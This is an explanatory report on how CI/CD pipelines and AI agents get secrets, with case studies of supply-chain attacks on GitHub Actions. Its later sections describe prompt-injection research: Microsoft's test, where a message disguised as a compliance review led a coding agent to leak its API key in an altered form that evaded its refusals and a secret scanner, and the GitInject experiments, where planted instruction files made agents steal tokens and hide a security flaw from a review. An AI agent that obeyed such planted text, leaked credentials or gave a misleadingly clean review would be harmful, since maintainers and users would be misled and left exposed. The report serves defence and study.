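# Giving secrets to AI agents and automated pipelines: per-request credential leases and repository-wide secret visibility

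## Secrets, pipelines and the principle of least privilege

Secret management is the part of computer security that controls who may hold passwords, keys and tokens, what they give access to and when they expire. Much of the software that needs these secrets runs unattended. Automated pipelines build, test and release programs, and AI agents now work inside them, sorting bug reports and proposing fixes. Both must prove to other services that they are authorized to act.

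Many build systems keep one store of secrets for each code repository and let any workflow in the repository request any secret in that store. This report calls that rule repository-wide visibility. The alternative is to decide on each request separately. If the request is approved, either the job gets a credential for a short time or a single use (a lease), or a trusted service (a broker) keeps the credential and makes the call for the job.

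A secret is a value that gives its holder access to a system. A credential is anything a program or person presents to a service to prove a right of access. Most credentials are secrets, but a signed statement of identity can also be a credential.

### From a code change to a published package

Suppose three programmers maintain a small library that converts dates between calendars. They keep the code on GitHub, a code-hosting site, and use its automation service, GitHub Actions. One of them fixes a bug and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the main copy. Machines carry out most of the steps from there to the release. This automated sequence is called the pipeline, or CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery).

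In GitHub's terminology, a workflow is a file of instructions stored in the repository with the code, and an event such as a new pull request starts it. The file contains one or more jobs. Each job runs on a runner, usually a fresh virtual machine, and consists of steps that run in order. A step is either a script or an action, a reusable piece of code that often comes from another repository. All the steps in a job share one runner, which makes it easy to pass files between them but also lets later steps read any secret that an earlier one leaves on the runner.

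The date library has two workflows. The test workflow runs on every pull request, copying the code onto the runner and testing it. The release workflow runs after the maintainers accept a change. Its build job packs the library into an archive, and its publish job uploads the archive to a public registry, where other programmers download it.

The pipeline needs credentials at three points. Copying the code requires permission to read the repository. One of the tests compares the library's answers with those of a paid calendar service, which requires a key. Uploading to the registry requires a publishing token. The build job only packs files, so it needs neither the key nor the publishing token.

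GitHub supplies the repository permission itself by creating a token named GITHUB_TOKEN at the start of each job. The token is valid only for the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, and on GitHub's own runners it lasts six hours at most. A maintainer gets the calendar key and the publishing token from the services that issue them, then enters a name and value for each on the repository's settings page. For a repository that belongs to an organisation, this requires write access. An organisation's owners can also store a secret once and share it among several repositories, and administrators can attach a secret to an "environment", a named deployment target with its own rules.

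The workflow file should contain only the secret's name. When the job runs, GitHub sends the value to the runner, and the step receives it as an input or an environment variable (a named value available to a running program). According to GitHub's *Secrets*, GitHub can read a secret only if a workflow explicitly includes it.

Delivered secrets are those that GitHub sends to the runner for a given job, while reachable secrets are all those that a party could obtain, including by editing a workflow file. The date library's test job receives the calendar key but not the publishing token. However, a programmer with write access could add the publishing token's name to the test workflow, and the next run would deliver it. GitHub states in its security guidance that anyone with write access to a repository has read access to every secret configured there.

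The calendar key and the publishing token in this example are static credentials, which stay valid until someone changes or revokes them. GitHub deletes the virtual machine after the job, but a copy of the token taken from the machine before then would still work a month later.

### What changes when the job is an AI agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) defines AI agents as hybrid systems that combine AI models with traditional software. A language model receives a task, plans the steps and calls tools. Some tools fetch information, for example by reading a file or searching, and others change things, such as by running a command or sending an email.

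Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub made agents of this kind available to every repository on github.com on October 28, 2026, through its Agentic Workflows. Maintainers describe a chore in plain English, such as labelling new bug reports or working out why a test failed, and the tool compiles the description into a standard workflow. GitHub intends these workflows to run alongside existing build and release pipelines, not to replace them. The date library's maintainers might add a workflow that reads each new bug report and suggests a fix.

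GitHub's *How They Work* describes traditional workflows as running pre-programmed steps with fixed if/then logic, and agentic workflows as interpreting their instructions in context. In a traditional workflow, a careful reviewer can find out where the publishing token goes by reading the publish step and the code it calls. A reviewer cannot trace a secret this way for an agent, because what the agent does with it may depend on a bug report filed after the review.

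The agent also has whatever access the job has. *GitInject* (2026), a study of attacks on AI-powered pipelines, lists what that usually includes: a repository token, the ability to post comments that all contributors see, and the ability to run commands on the runner. By contrast, Rojas describes GitHub's own product as read-only by default, with a separate job that applies the agent's proposed changes after an automated scan. Those protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that a maintainer adds, according to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), so an agent's safety depends on how it is configured.

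### Least privilege

The standard rule for how much access a job should have comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which says that each program and each user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply, and a boarding agent can also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline may want to keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management, since an agent who doesn't have the list can't be persuaded to hand it over.

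The principle limits the damage from an accident and shortens the investigation afterwards. If the date library's publishing token leaks and only the publish job ever received it, the maintainers have one job to examine. The principle is difficult to apply because it is often hard to know in advance what a job will need.

Saltzer and Schroeder paired least privilege with the principle that the default should be no access, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a system requires explicit permission, a mistake tends to deny access to someone who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a system that allows everything not on a list lets someone in and may go unnoticed for years. Repository-wide visibility is closer to the second kind of system for anyone who can edit a workflow.

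### The confused deputy

Least privilege does not settle what happens when a program needs its access but someone else influences how it uses that access. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about this from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

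A confused deputy is a program that uses its legitimate authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. The compiler had one authority from its user and another from its installation, and it could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Hardy finds the obvious fixes inadequate. The compiler could reject the name of the billing file, but other files in the directory were also sensitive. It could reject the whole directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. Tymshare's engineers let a program switch between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two.

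Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an "unforgeable ticket" for a particular object. The ticket both identifies the file and authorises its holder to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a ticket for the output file, and can't direct that output to the billing file without a ticket for it. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capability systems are fundamentally different.

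The compiler's power over the billing file is an example of ambient authority, which a program has because of where it runs, whatever it is doing. The ticket for the output file is authority that someone handed over for a purpose. Pipelines contain both. GITHUB_TOKEN is ambient because, as GitHub Security Lab points out, every action in a job can access it, even if the workflow never references it. The publishing token is closer to a ticket, because the workflow passes it to one step. It is still a poor ticket, because it does not specify which archive to upload, and whoever holds it can publish anything the registry allows with that token.

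An AI agent on a runner closely resembles Hardy's compiler when it follows an instruction in a stranger's bug report using the authority of the job's token.

### Four cases

Arguments about secrets in pipelines often go wrong because the people arguing have different attackers in mind. Most attackers fit one of four cases, and a defence that works in one case can be useless in another.

In an edited-workflow attack, the attacker gains permission to change workflow files, usually by stealing a programmer's credentials, and writes a workflow that retrieves secrets. GitHub describes recent attacks in which intruders used compromised GitHub credentials to push malicious workflows that stole more pipeline credentials. The risk depends on which secrets a job can reach, because the attacker chooses which ones it requests.

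In the *hostile step* case, the workflow is legitimate and unmodified, but the attacker controls one of the actions it uses. Workflows often refer to an action by a tag, a movable label such as a version number. GitHub (2026) warns that if the attacker moves the tag, malicious code can enter the workflow "without a change to your repository". GitHub's lockfiles, in public preview since October 2026, tie each run to the exact code that the maintainers locked, but they cannot show whether that code was safe to begin with.

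GitHub's own pages differ on what a hostile step can access. According to GitHub's security guidance, a compromised action can access all the secrets configured on the repository. GitHub Security Lab limits this to the secrets that the job references or uses, plus the repository token. The narrower account fits how secrets are delivered, so an estimate of the exposure here should start with the delivered secrets. An attacker could still go further with a repository token that has write permission.

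Prompt injection is the placing of text in material an AI agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. The attacker may have no access to the repository beyond the ability to file a bug report. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes security advice, identifies the danger as running an AI assistant in a workflow that untrusted people can trigger and that also has secrets or a token with write permission. The agent may then leak a secret, or take an unauthorised action without the secret ever leaving the runner.

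Honest mistakes can cause harm without an attacker. A tool fails and prints its settings, including a password, into the job's log, or an agent misreads its task and changes the wrong thing. GitHub blanks out secrets that appear in logs but does not guarantee this, because the software largely looks for exact matches and can miss a secret in another encoding. In November 2026, GitHub began a public preview of a scanner that searches the logs of finished runs for leaked secrets (GitHub, 2026), but it finds a leak only after the secret is in the log.

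### Who, what and how long

A credential's safety depends on who can obtain it, what it permits, and how long it works. Improving one of these doesn't necessarily improve the others, but people often talk as if it did.

Determining who can access a secret is harder than it looks. Saltzer and Schroeder asked how one would find out whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. One has to check the file's current permissions, then whether O'Hara can change those permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. In a pipeline, the same check starts with the list of secrets in a workflow file, then turns to who can edit that file.

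What a credential permits depends on the service that accepts it, and the access can be very broad. A maintainer of the date library who is in a hurry might store a personal SSH key, a login key for their own account, so that a workflow can fetch code from a second repository. GitHub advises against ever doing this. The key gives read and write access to all the maintainer's personal repositories and to every repository they can access through an organisation. Storing it indirectly extends this access to everyone who can write to the workflow's repository.

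| Credential | Who can obtain it | What it permits | How long it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| GITHUB_TOKEN | Every action in the job | Work on one repository, within the job's permissions | Until the job ends, or six hours at most on GitHub's runners |
| Publishing token in the repository's store | The publish job, and anyone who can edit a workflow | New releases of the date library | Until someone revokes it |
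| Personal SSH key in the repository's store | Any job that names it, and anyone who can edit a workflow | Reading and writing every repository its owner can reach | Until its owner removes it |

npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, offers a way to publish without a stored token, and it shows how the answers come apart. A maintainer tells npm which workflow may publish a package. As Mozilla's *GitHub/Repository Security/GitHub Workflows & Actions* explains, each release then uses a short-lived signed token specific to that workflow. If the date library moved to this arrangement and gave up its old token, fewer jobs could publish it and there would be no long-lived token to steal. The permission itself would be as broad as before: whoever controlled the release workflow while it ran could still publish a malicious version.

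## What repository-wide secret visibility allows

GitHub Actions stores secrets at the organisation, repository and environment levels. An organisation's owners can make each of its secrets available to all repositories, only the private ones, or a chosen list. Suppose the date library belongs to an organisation that has shared the key to a cloud account with every repository it owns. Any workflow in the library can reference that key, even if the three maintainers don't know it exists.

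If secrets at different levels share a name, an environment's value overrides the repository's, which overrides the organisation's. According to GitHub's *Secrets reference*, an organisation can store up to 1,000 secrets, and each repository and each environment up to 100. A workflow can use all of its repository's secrets, all of an environment's, and the first 100 (in alphabetical order) of the organisation secrets available to it, so one job could receive 300 secrets.

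### How GitHub decides what to send

GitHub reads organisation and repository secrets when it queues a workflow run, but it reads environment secrets later, when a job that names the environment starts. Maintainers can therefore require a reviewer to approve the job before it gets the environment's secrets. Organisation and repository secrets have no such approval step.

GitHub can limit which secrets it sends to a workflow only if the workflow file spells out their names. A workflow can also request all secrets at once, or build a secret's name while it runs, for example by joining a prefix to the name of the server it is deploying to. *Excessive Secrets Exposure*, GitHub's help page for a code scanning warning, explains that in either case GitHub cannot tell in advance which secrets the workflow needs, so it passes all the available ones to the runner, including the organisation's.

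A maintainer can trigger this by accident. Suppose the library's tests use one calendar key for a trial server and another for the live one, and someone saves a few lines by computing the key's name. The publishing token and the organisation's cloud key would then go to the test machine on every run, even though the file names neither.

Teams sometimes have one workflow call another to avoid copying the same instructions into many repositories. The caller can pass on particular secrets or use a setting that passes on all the repository's secrets. Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, warns that with this setting, a flaw in the called workflow could expose secrets unrelated to its purpose.

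### What a hostile step can read

A workflow can pass a secret to a single step, but this does not hide it from the other steps in the job, because they all share one runner.

GitHub's page on compromised runners lists places where hostile code can find secrets. Any code running in a step can read a secret stored in that step's environment variables. If the workflow inserts a secret directly into a script, the runner writes the finished script, including the secret, to disk. The runner program also keeps secrets in memory. GitHub removes those that neither the workflow nor an included action references, but acknowledges that "a determined attacker" can harvest the rest, along with the repository token.

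If the date library's maintainers built, tested and published in one job, giving the publishing token only to the last step would not help. An earlier action, such as a formatter, could read the token from the runner's memory or leave something behind to capture it later. Publishing in a separate job helps because GitHub-hosted runners give each job a new virtual machine.

The separation is weaker on a self-hosted runner, a machine that the repository's owners provide. Hostile code can stay on the machine after its job ends and still be there when the next one starts. An organisation can also share the machine among several repositories, and GitHub warns that one job may be able to read secrets that another passes on the command line. Required reviews for environment secrets do not fix this, because a reviewer approves the job without knowing what is already on the machine.

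Log masking does not keep secrets from code either. The runner has to hold a value to recognise and mask it, so by then code in the job could already have read the secret. Hostile code can also send the value to another server without writing to the log. Masking can also miss values logged by accident if a maintainer has packed several into one structured secret.

### tj-actions/changed-files

On March 14, 2025, an attacker used these weaknesses on a large scale through tj-actions/changed-files, an action used by about 23,000 repositories. The action lists the files that a proposed change touches, and maintainers often use it to decide which tests to run. The attacker had gained write access to the action's repository and moved its version tags to malicious code. Workflows that referred to the action by tag then ran that code.

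The code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them to the job's log, encoded so that masking would miss them. Anyone can read the logs of a public repository, so the attacker did not need a server to collect the results. GitHub took the action down the next day and restored it after its maintainers removed the malicious code.

News reports described 23,000 repositories as at risk. The security company Endor Labs later found 218 repositories whose logs exposed secrets, about 1 percent of the 23,000. Most of the leaked secrets were temporary repository tokens, which expire when the job ends. A smaller number of repositories leaked longer-lasting credentials for package registries and cloud services.

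The larger number counts repositories that used the action, but a leak required a workflow to run the bad version during roughly one day, with a secret in memory and a log that outsiders could read. The smaller number leaves out private repositories whose logs contained secrets that only their members could see.

Each victim could lose only the secrets delivered to the job that ran the malicious code. If a project stored forty secrets but the job that listed changed files received only the repository token, the malicious code found only that token. If the same workflow had requested its secrets by computed names, all forty would have been in memory.

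### The repository token

A hostile step that has a repository token with write access can do more than misuse the secrets delivered to it. It can also change a build script that a later job will run with other secrets, or replace the files in a release.

*Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (Koishybayev et al., 2022) examined 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and found that 99.8 percent were overprivileged, because their tokens could write to the repository when read access would have been enough. This figure, which is still cited, describes token permissions under the defaults of the time and doesn't measure how many stored secrets a workflow could obtain.

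*Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo, 2022) describes the two defaults GitHub then offered for the token, a permissive one with full access to the repository's resources and a restricted one that could only read its content. The paper also reports 24,905 security issues from a scan of 646 repositories in the supply chains of 50 open-source projects. Only 20 of these were flaws that an attacker could exploit directly. The rest were misconfigurations, a category that includes out-of-date components and references by movable tag, so the total is a poor measure of how many projects an attacker could break into.

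In 2023 GitHub made its workflow tokens read-only by default. A hostile step in a new repository therefore gets a much weaker token than it would have in 2022, unless the maintainers have given it more permissions. Sonar advises special care with organisations and repositories created before the change, which may still have the older setting.

The change does little against a person who can edit workflow files. GitHub notes that anyone with write access can create or modify a workflow and raise the token's permissions there. A read-only token also does not restrict access to the stored secrets, which GitHub delivers separately.

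### GitLab, Jenkins and CircleCI

On some other build systems, a compromised step like the one in tj-actions would usually expose more secrets. By default, GitLab puts a project's variables, including secret ones and any inherited from its group, in the environment of every job. Maintainers can restrict a variable to protected branches and tags by marking it as protected, or restrict it to one deployment environment. A programmer who can push only to unprotected branches cannot get a protected variable by editing the pipeline file there, so in this respect it is harder to reach than a GitHub repository secret.

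CircleCI likewise gives a project's environment variables to every job in the project. For secrets that several projects share, it has "contexts", which are named groups of variables. A job receives a context's variables only if the configuration file names that context. An organisation can restrict a context to certain groups of people.

Jenkins works more like GitHub. An administrator stores credentials for the whole server or for a folder of jobs, and a job's script requests them by identifier. Any job in the folder can request any of the folder's credentials, so someone who can edit one job's script can usually obtain credentials meant for other jobs in the folder. Many teams keep the script in the code repository, where anyone with write access to the code can edit it.

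### Code from outside contributors

Most people who propose changes to a public project have no write access to it. They make their own copy, called a fork, change the code there and open a pull request. Maintainers want the change tested before they spend time on it, which means running a stranger's code. The danger depends mainly on which event starts the workflow.

The standard event for running a workflow on a pull request is `pull_request`. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* describes it as unusual because the run uses the workflow file from the proposed merge, which an outsider can rewrite. GitHub therefore withholds stored secrets, such as the publishing token, from a fork's run and makes the repository token read-only.

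The `pull_request_target` event also responds to a pull request, but it takes the workflow file from the project's default branch. Because the maintainers control that file, GitHub supplies the secrets and can supply a token with write permission. Maintainers use this event to label a stranger's pull request or post a test result on it. GitHub's *Secret types* states that Actions does not pass secrets to workflows triggered by a pull request from a fork, which is correct for `pull_request` but not for `pull_request_target`.

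| What starts the run | Source of the workflow file | Stored secrets | Repository token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push to a branch | The pushed commit | Available | Set by the repository's defaults and the workflow file |
| `pull_request` from a branch in the same repository | The proposed merge | Available | Set by the repository's defaults and the workflow file |
| `pull_request` from a fork | The proposed merge, which an outsider controls | Withheld | Read-only |
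| `pull_request_target` from a fork | The default branch | Available | May have write permission |

The trouble begins when maintainers need a secret to test outside code. For example, a stranger sends the date library a fix for leap years. The workflow runs under `pull_request`, so it gets no calendar key, and the test that compares the library's answers with the paid service fails. A maintainer switches the event to `pull_request_target`. The test passes, but only because it now runs on the old code from the default branch. The maintainer then changes the workflow to fetch the stranger's version, and everything appears to work.

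At this point anyone on the internet can run code on a machine that holds the calendar key. An attacker can put hostile instructions in the test command, a build script, a configuration file or a new dependency, without changing the workflow file. The attack, which security researchers call a "pwn request", works even if nobody merges the pull request. On its own it exposes only the secrets delivered to the job, so the attacker would get the library's calendar key but not its publishing token, unless the job's repository token had write access.

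Attackers now look for such mistakes automatically. *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory sent through an Open Source Security Foundation mailing list, describes hackerbot-claw, an autonomous campaign that scanned public repositories for insecure workflows and used them to steal credentials. The campaign compromised several well-known open-source projects.

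GitHub has also had to fix the event itself. Until December 2025, a run under `pull_request_target` could take its workflow file from any branch that a pull request targeted. If a project fixed a dangerous workflow on its main branch but forgot an old branch that still had the earlier version, an attacker could run that version by opening a pull request against the old branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) announced that from December 8 the file would always come from the default branch. In 2026 GitHub also changed its standard tool for fetching code to refuse the most common forms of the pwn request by default (GitHub, 2026).

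Other events can create the same danger. For example, a comment on a bug report can start a workflow that has access to secrets, and that workflow may download and run code from a stranger's pull request.

### What write access obtains

An attacker with write access can edit a workflow to read the repository's secrets, even though GitHub's settings page does not display a secret's value after it is saved. The attacker does not need to find a badly written workflow, because a push runs the workflow file in the pushed commit. When GitHub (2026) introduced optional rules on who may start a run, it acknowledged that an attacker with repository access could modify that file.

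Merge rules do not prevent this. Even if the date library required two approvals for every change to its main branch, an intruder with one maintainer's login could still create a new branch, add a workflow that references the publishing token and push it. The workflow would run immediately. By the time a reviewer looked, the intruder would have the token and might have deleted the branch.

A campaign that began in September 2026 exploited this visibility. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Gheist*, report that the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to add a workflow to every repository each token could reach. The security company Wiz, where they work, recovered more than 13,500 of the added branches from more than 850 compromised accounts. The workflow requested every secret in the repository at once and printed them to its log in an encoded form that masking did not catch. The attackers then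 downloaded the log through GitHub itself and deleted the run seconds later, so monitoring for connections to suspicious servers would not have detected the theft.

The attack's workflow gave its own repository token no permissions, but this did not limit the secrets it could request. Where a repository had environments, one version of the attack also created a job for each environment to collect its secrets, which McCarthy and Ramati say are often production credentials. An environment with no approval rule therefore gives its secrets little extra protection.

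The attack failed in the public repositories that Wiz checked, because GitHub had started holding suspicious runs there in July until a collaborator approved them. The hold did not cover private repositories, so the workflows ran there. In some organisations, someone used stolen cloud credentials hours later to list the contents of the cloud account's secret store.

### The wfx campaign

A larger attack started on November 10, 2026. The security company Aikido found 4,837 compromised accounts opening test pull requests in 61,764 repositories (Zorz, 2026, *Check your GitHub repos*). The attacker's program, named wfx, ran in more than 1,800 of them and sent secrets and cloud credentials to the attacker. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* gives the figure as at least 1,835, or about 3 percent of the repositories tested.

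As with tj-actions, the larger number is easy to misread. Zorz writes that the attacker pushed the program into tens of thousands of repositories, while StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom* puts the number in the thousands. *WFX Phantom* separates the test pull requests, which checked whether a stolen token could write, from the program, which the attacker pushed only where the permissions and setup would let it run. StepSecurity's account fits the attacker's method better, since the pull requests contained only a harmless-looking note.

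The attacker used valid stolen tokens, not a flaw in GitHub Actions. Many of the tokens belonged to people who could write to other people's projects, and 10,431 of the test pull requests went to repositories that the compromised account did not own. StepSecurity also traced 173 of them, from 19 accounts, to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app for the hosting service Fly.io, though it found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io itself. A list of who can reach a repository's secrets therefore needs to include the apps to which its programmers have granted write access.

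The secrets the program could take depended on where the attacker put it. In some repositories, the attacker edited an existing workflow or added a new one on a temporary branch. The program could then request every secret GitHub would give to the repository, including the organisation's shared secrets. It could also request environment secrets if the workflow named the environment and no rule blocked the job. StepSecurity says the program collected every Actions secret, the runner's memory and any cloud credentials on the machine.

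In other cases the attacker left the workflow files unchanged and hid the program in a script that the pipeline already ran, or set it to run when the job installed its packages. GitHub's delivery rules imply that these copies could take only what the job had received and anything else they found on the machine. A copy in the date library's tests would have taken the calendar key but not the publishing token. Aikido's total covers all of these methods, so the number of repositories that lost all their secrets cannot be determined from it.

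The owners of an affected repository may not be able to find out either, because the attacker usually reversed the change within a minute and deleted the run with its logs, often leaving only a gap in the run numbers. Without that record, it is hard to reconstruct what the runner received. Zorz advises treating every secret and cloud role that the workflows could reach as compromised.

The hold that stopped the September campaign in public repositories evidently did not stop this one everywhere. Outside researchers can see little of private repositories, so most of the runs that Aikido counted were presumably in public ones. Hiding the program in an ordinary script may have helped, since the workflow file then looks the same as before, but neither account establishes why the runs went ahead.

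Replacing the stolen secrets was not always enough to end the intrusion. The program used the cloud credentials it found to create long-lived access keys on Amazon's cloud and to change a role there so that any customer's account could use it. On Microsoft's cloud, it registered a new trusted identity that let workflows in the compromised repository keep signing in after the owners had replaced every token. The owners had to find and remove these changes in each cloud account.

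## AI agents that can read pipeline secrets

The attackers behind the September and November campaigns needed stolen tokens before they could take anything else. If a pipeline includes an AI agent, an attacker may only need to submit a bug report, because the agent reads the report before choosing which commands to run. The agent may also find credentials on the runner that nobody meant it to use.

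A flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Action showed how hard it is to predict what an agent can reach. The action runs the Claude Code agent inside a GitHub workflow and gives it one tool for running commands and another for reading files. For workflows that outsiders can trigger, Anthropic had confined the command tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, and removed secrets from that tool's environment variables. Microsoft (2026) found that the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the agent's own process. Linux presents a process's environment variables as a file, so the agent could open that file and read the API key used for its calls to Claude.

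In a lab test, Microsoft posted a message disguised as a compliance review. The agent read the key it uses to call its model and printed it in a slightly altered form, which got past both the model's refusals and GitHub's secret scanner. Anthropic blocked access to files like the one that held the key on May 5, 2026, six days after Microsoft reported the flaw. Stricter delivery of secrets would not have prevented this leak, because the agent needs that key unless a broker outside the job calls the model for it.

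Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two" for these workflows, under which an agent should do at most two of three things: process untrusted text, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside. The date library's bug-report agent reads strangers' text and posts comments, so under this rule it should have no access to secrets.

An agent can also do harm without access to a secret. Microsoft describes an attempted attack on a copy of a large documentation project, where a bot answered bug reports and could open pull requests. A report disguised as a feature request got the bot to propose a page containing hidden code. If someone had merged the pull request, the code would have stolen readers' login sessions.

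### The GitInject experiments

*GitInject* tested attacks like these in real pipelines. For each run, the researchers' software created a temporary public repository on GitHub, installed a workflow and its secrets, and submitted a pull request or bug report containing the attack. GitHub then ran the workflow as usual. The software checked the outcome through GitHub's interface, for example by looking for a token in a comment. It then deleted the repository.

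The study covered eleven attack scenarios and four agents: Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini and Cline (a coding agent that used OpenAI models in these tests). The agents started automatically, without a maintainer's approval. The researchers ran each attack five times on every model they tried it against.

Using real runners changed the results. The researchers also tried 69 combinations of attack, model and task in three older test suites that only imitate an agent's tools. Fourteen of the 69 worked on GitHub, but one suite missed ten of those and the other two missed all fourteen, mainly because their imitation runners lacked the files where a real runner keeps credentials. Imitation can also exaggerate a danger. An attack that moved a release tag worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started when the attack came from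 an outsider's fork.

Five of the eleven scenarios ran against more than one agent's workflow, and one covered two separate thefts, making 23 pairings of attack and workflow. The attacks succeeded in 15 pairings: 5 of 10 for obtaining a credential, 5 of 6 for misleading a code reviewer, 1 of 3 for listing the owner's private repositories, and all 4 for running up the owner's AI bill.

The figure of 5 in 10 overstates how often the newest models in the study leaked credentials, because a pairing counted as a success if the attack worked on any model tested in it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 leaked no credentials. Only the two successful thefts from the Gemini workflow also worked on the newest model tested there, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

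Five runs are also very few. On GitHub, every attack either worked all five times against a given model or failed all five times, which looks more conclusive than it is. The study uses the Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the range of success rates that fits a small sample. If an attack fails in all *n* runs, the upper end of the 95 percent interval is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z \approx 1.96.$$

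For *n* = 5 this gives 3.84 / 8.84, or 43.4 percent. An attack that failed all five times could still work in about two out of five attempts, and an attacker can keep trying by opening more pull requests. Likewise, an attack that worked all five times could have a true success rate as low as 56.6 percent. Bringing the upper limit down to 5 percent would take 73 failures in a row.

A separate check suggests that the results did not depend on the attacks' exact wording. The researchers had a model rewrite two of the attacks in ten ways for each place where the text could appear. Every rewrite had the same outcome as the original, but the researchers tested only one Claude model and ran each version once.

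### Why configuration files worked better

Four of the five successful credential thefts used a configuration file, such as `CLAUDE.md` for Claude or `GEMINI.md` for Gemini. Maintainers use this file to tell coding agents how to build the code or what style to follow. The agent's software loads it before the task begins and instructs the model to treat it as coming from the project's owners.

A review workflow usually fetches the proposed merge so that the agent can read the new code. If a stranger's leap-year fix for the date library also adds an instruction file, the workflow fetches that too, and the agent's software loads it as though the maintainers had written it, with nothing to show the model that they didn't.

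The text of a pull request reaches the model with less authority than a configuration file, and newer models often refuse instructions they find there. *GitInject* compared nine models, and six refused every attack in the text of a pull request or bug report, excluding the one meant to run up the owner's bill. Only two, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, also refused both attacks in configuration files. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the text attacks but followed the ones in configuration files, so a newer model is not a dependable fix.

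The clearest comparison involved Gemini's own API key, which Google's software removes from the environment of any command the agent runs but keeps in the main process. An instruction to recover the key from that process failed in every run on three Gemini models when it was in the pull request's description, but worked in every run when it was in `GEMINI.md`.

For this test, the researchers switched Google's workflow to `pull_request_target`, because GitHub would otherwise have withheld the key from a fork. Google's documentation for that option includes a security warning. *GitInject* argues that an attacker can still steal the repository token under the standard `pull_request` event. Under GitHub's usual rules, however, a fork's run for that event gets a read-only token and no stored key for calling a model. The Claude and Codex results therefore apply most directly to projects that have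 loosened those rules, or to attackers who can push a branch to the repository itself.

Two of the Claude attacks, one on the token and one on the review, also worked outside GitHub. Launched from a configuration file, they succeeded five times out of five on both GitLab and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The attempt to steal a token through the pull request's text failed on GitHub and GitLab but worked every time on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect, but did not confirm, that their Hugging Face agent did not separate a user's text from the owner's instructions.

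An agent's developer can close this route by having the agent take its instructions from the maintainers' branch. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a settings file in a pull request could make Claude Code Action run an attacker's code, which could then steal the workflow's secrets. Before the agent starts, version 1.0.74 restores such settings from the pull request's target branch. By late April 2026 the action also restored the main `CLAUDE.md` file, but the programmer mahangu (2026) pointed out in *fix* that it missed `CLAUDE.md` files in subfolders, which Claude Code also loads.

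A project with that protection should be safe from the Claude attack that used the main file. But the list of files to restore will keep growing, because agent makers keep adding new kinds of configuration.

### What the defences stopped

*GitInject* then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. It also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much each defence impaired their work.

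| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not leave the repository token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 | 4 |
| Accept only trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token off disk, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
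| Those three plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 |

The first defence is a one-line change that stops GitHub's standard tool for fetching code from saving the repository token in a settings file on the runner. The tool saves the token so that later steps can use it, but an agent that can read files can find it there too. The change stopped three thefts and did not affect the ordinary tasks. It did not protect the Gemini key, which was in the memory of a running program.

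Restricting the tools also stopped the theft of that key, because the agent could no longer run the command that recovered it. The agent also could no longer do one ordinary task that needed the command line. The tests covered only particular commands, so another route to the key may remain.

Five attacks still worked despite the tool restriction. One used a very long text to run up the owner's bill by about $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7. The other four manipulated the agent's judgment.

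In one of those four, the attacker added a security module with a subtle flaw that could let someone guess a secret by measuring response times. An instruction file in the same pull request told the agent not to comment on that type of code because another team would review it. Claude obeyed and reported only minor problems. When the researchers ran the same review without the instruction file, Claude found the flaw.

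The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential for this attack. The agent reads the code and posts a review, as its job allows, and the attacker benefits from what the review leaves out. If the date library's maintainers trusted such a review and merged the change, their release workflow would publish the flawed code with a valid token. Having the token expire a minute later would not prevent this.

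Removing Markdown files stopped the three manipulations that relied on instruction files but not the one in the pull request description. Preventing the agent from merging changes on its own stopped none of the nine, because the maintainers still received the misleading review and the agent could still leak credentials.

Accepting only trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but mostly because every attack in the researchers' test came from an outsider, so the filter kept the agent from reading it. The filter would not catch a hostile instruction file that someone had already merged, and a project that wants automatic reviews for outside contributors would lose them.

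### How many workflows are open to attack

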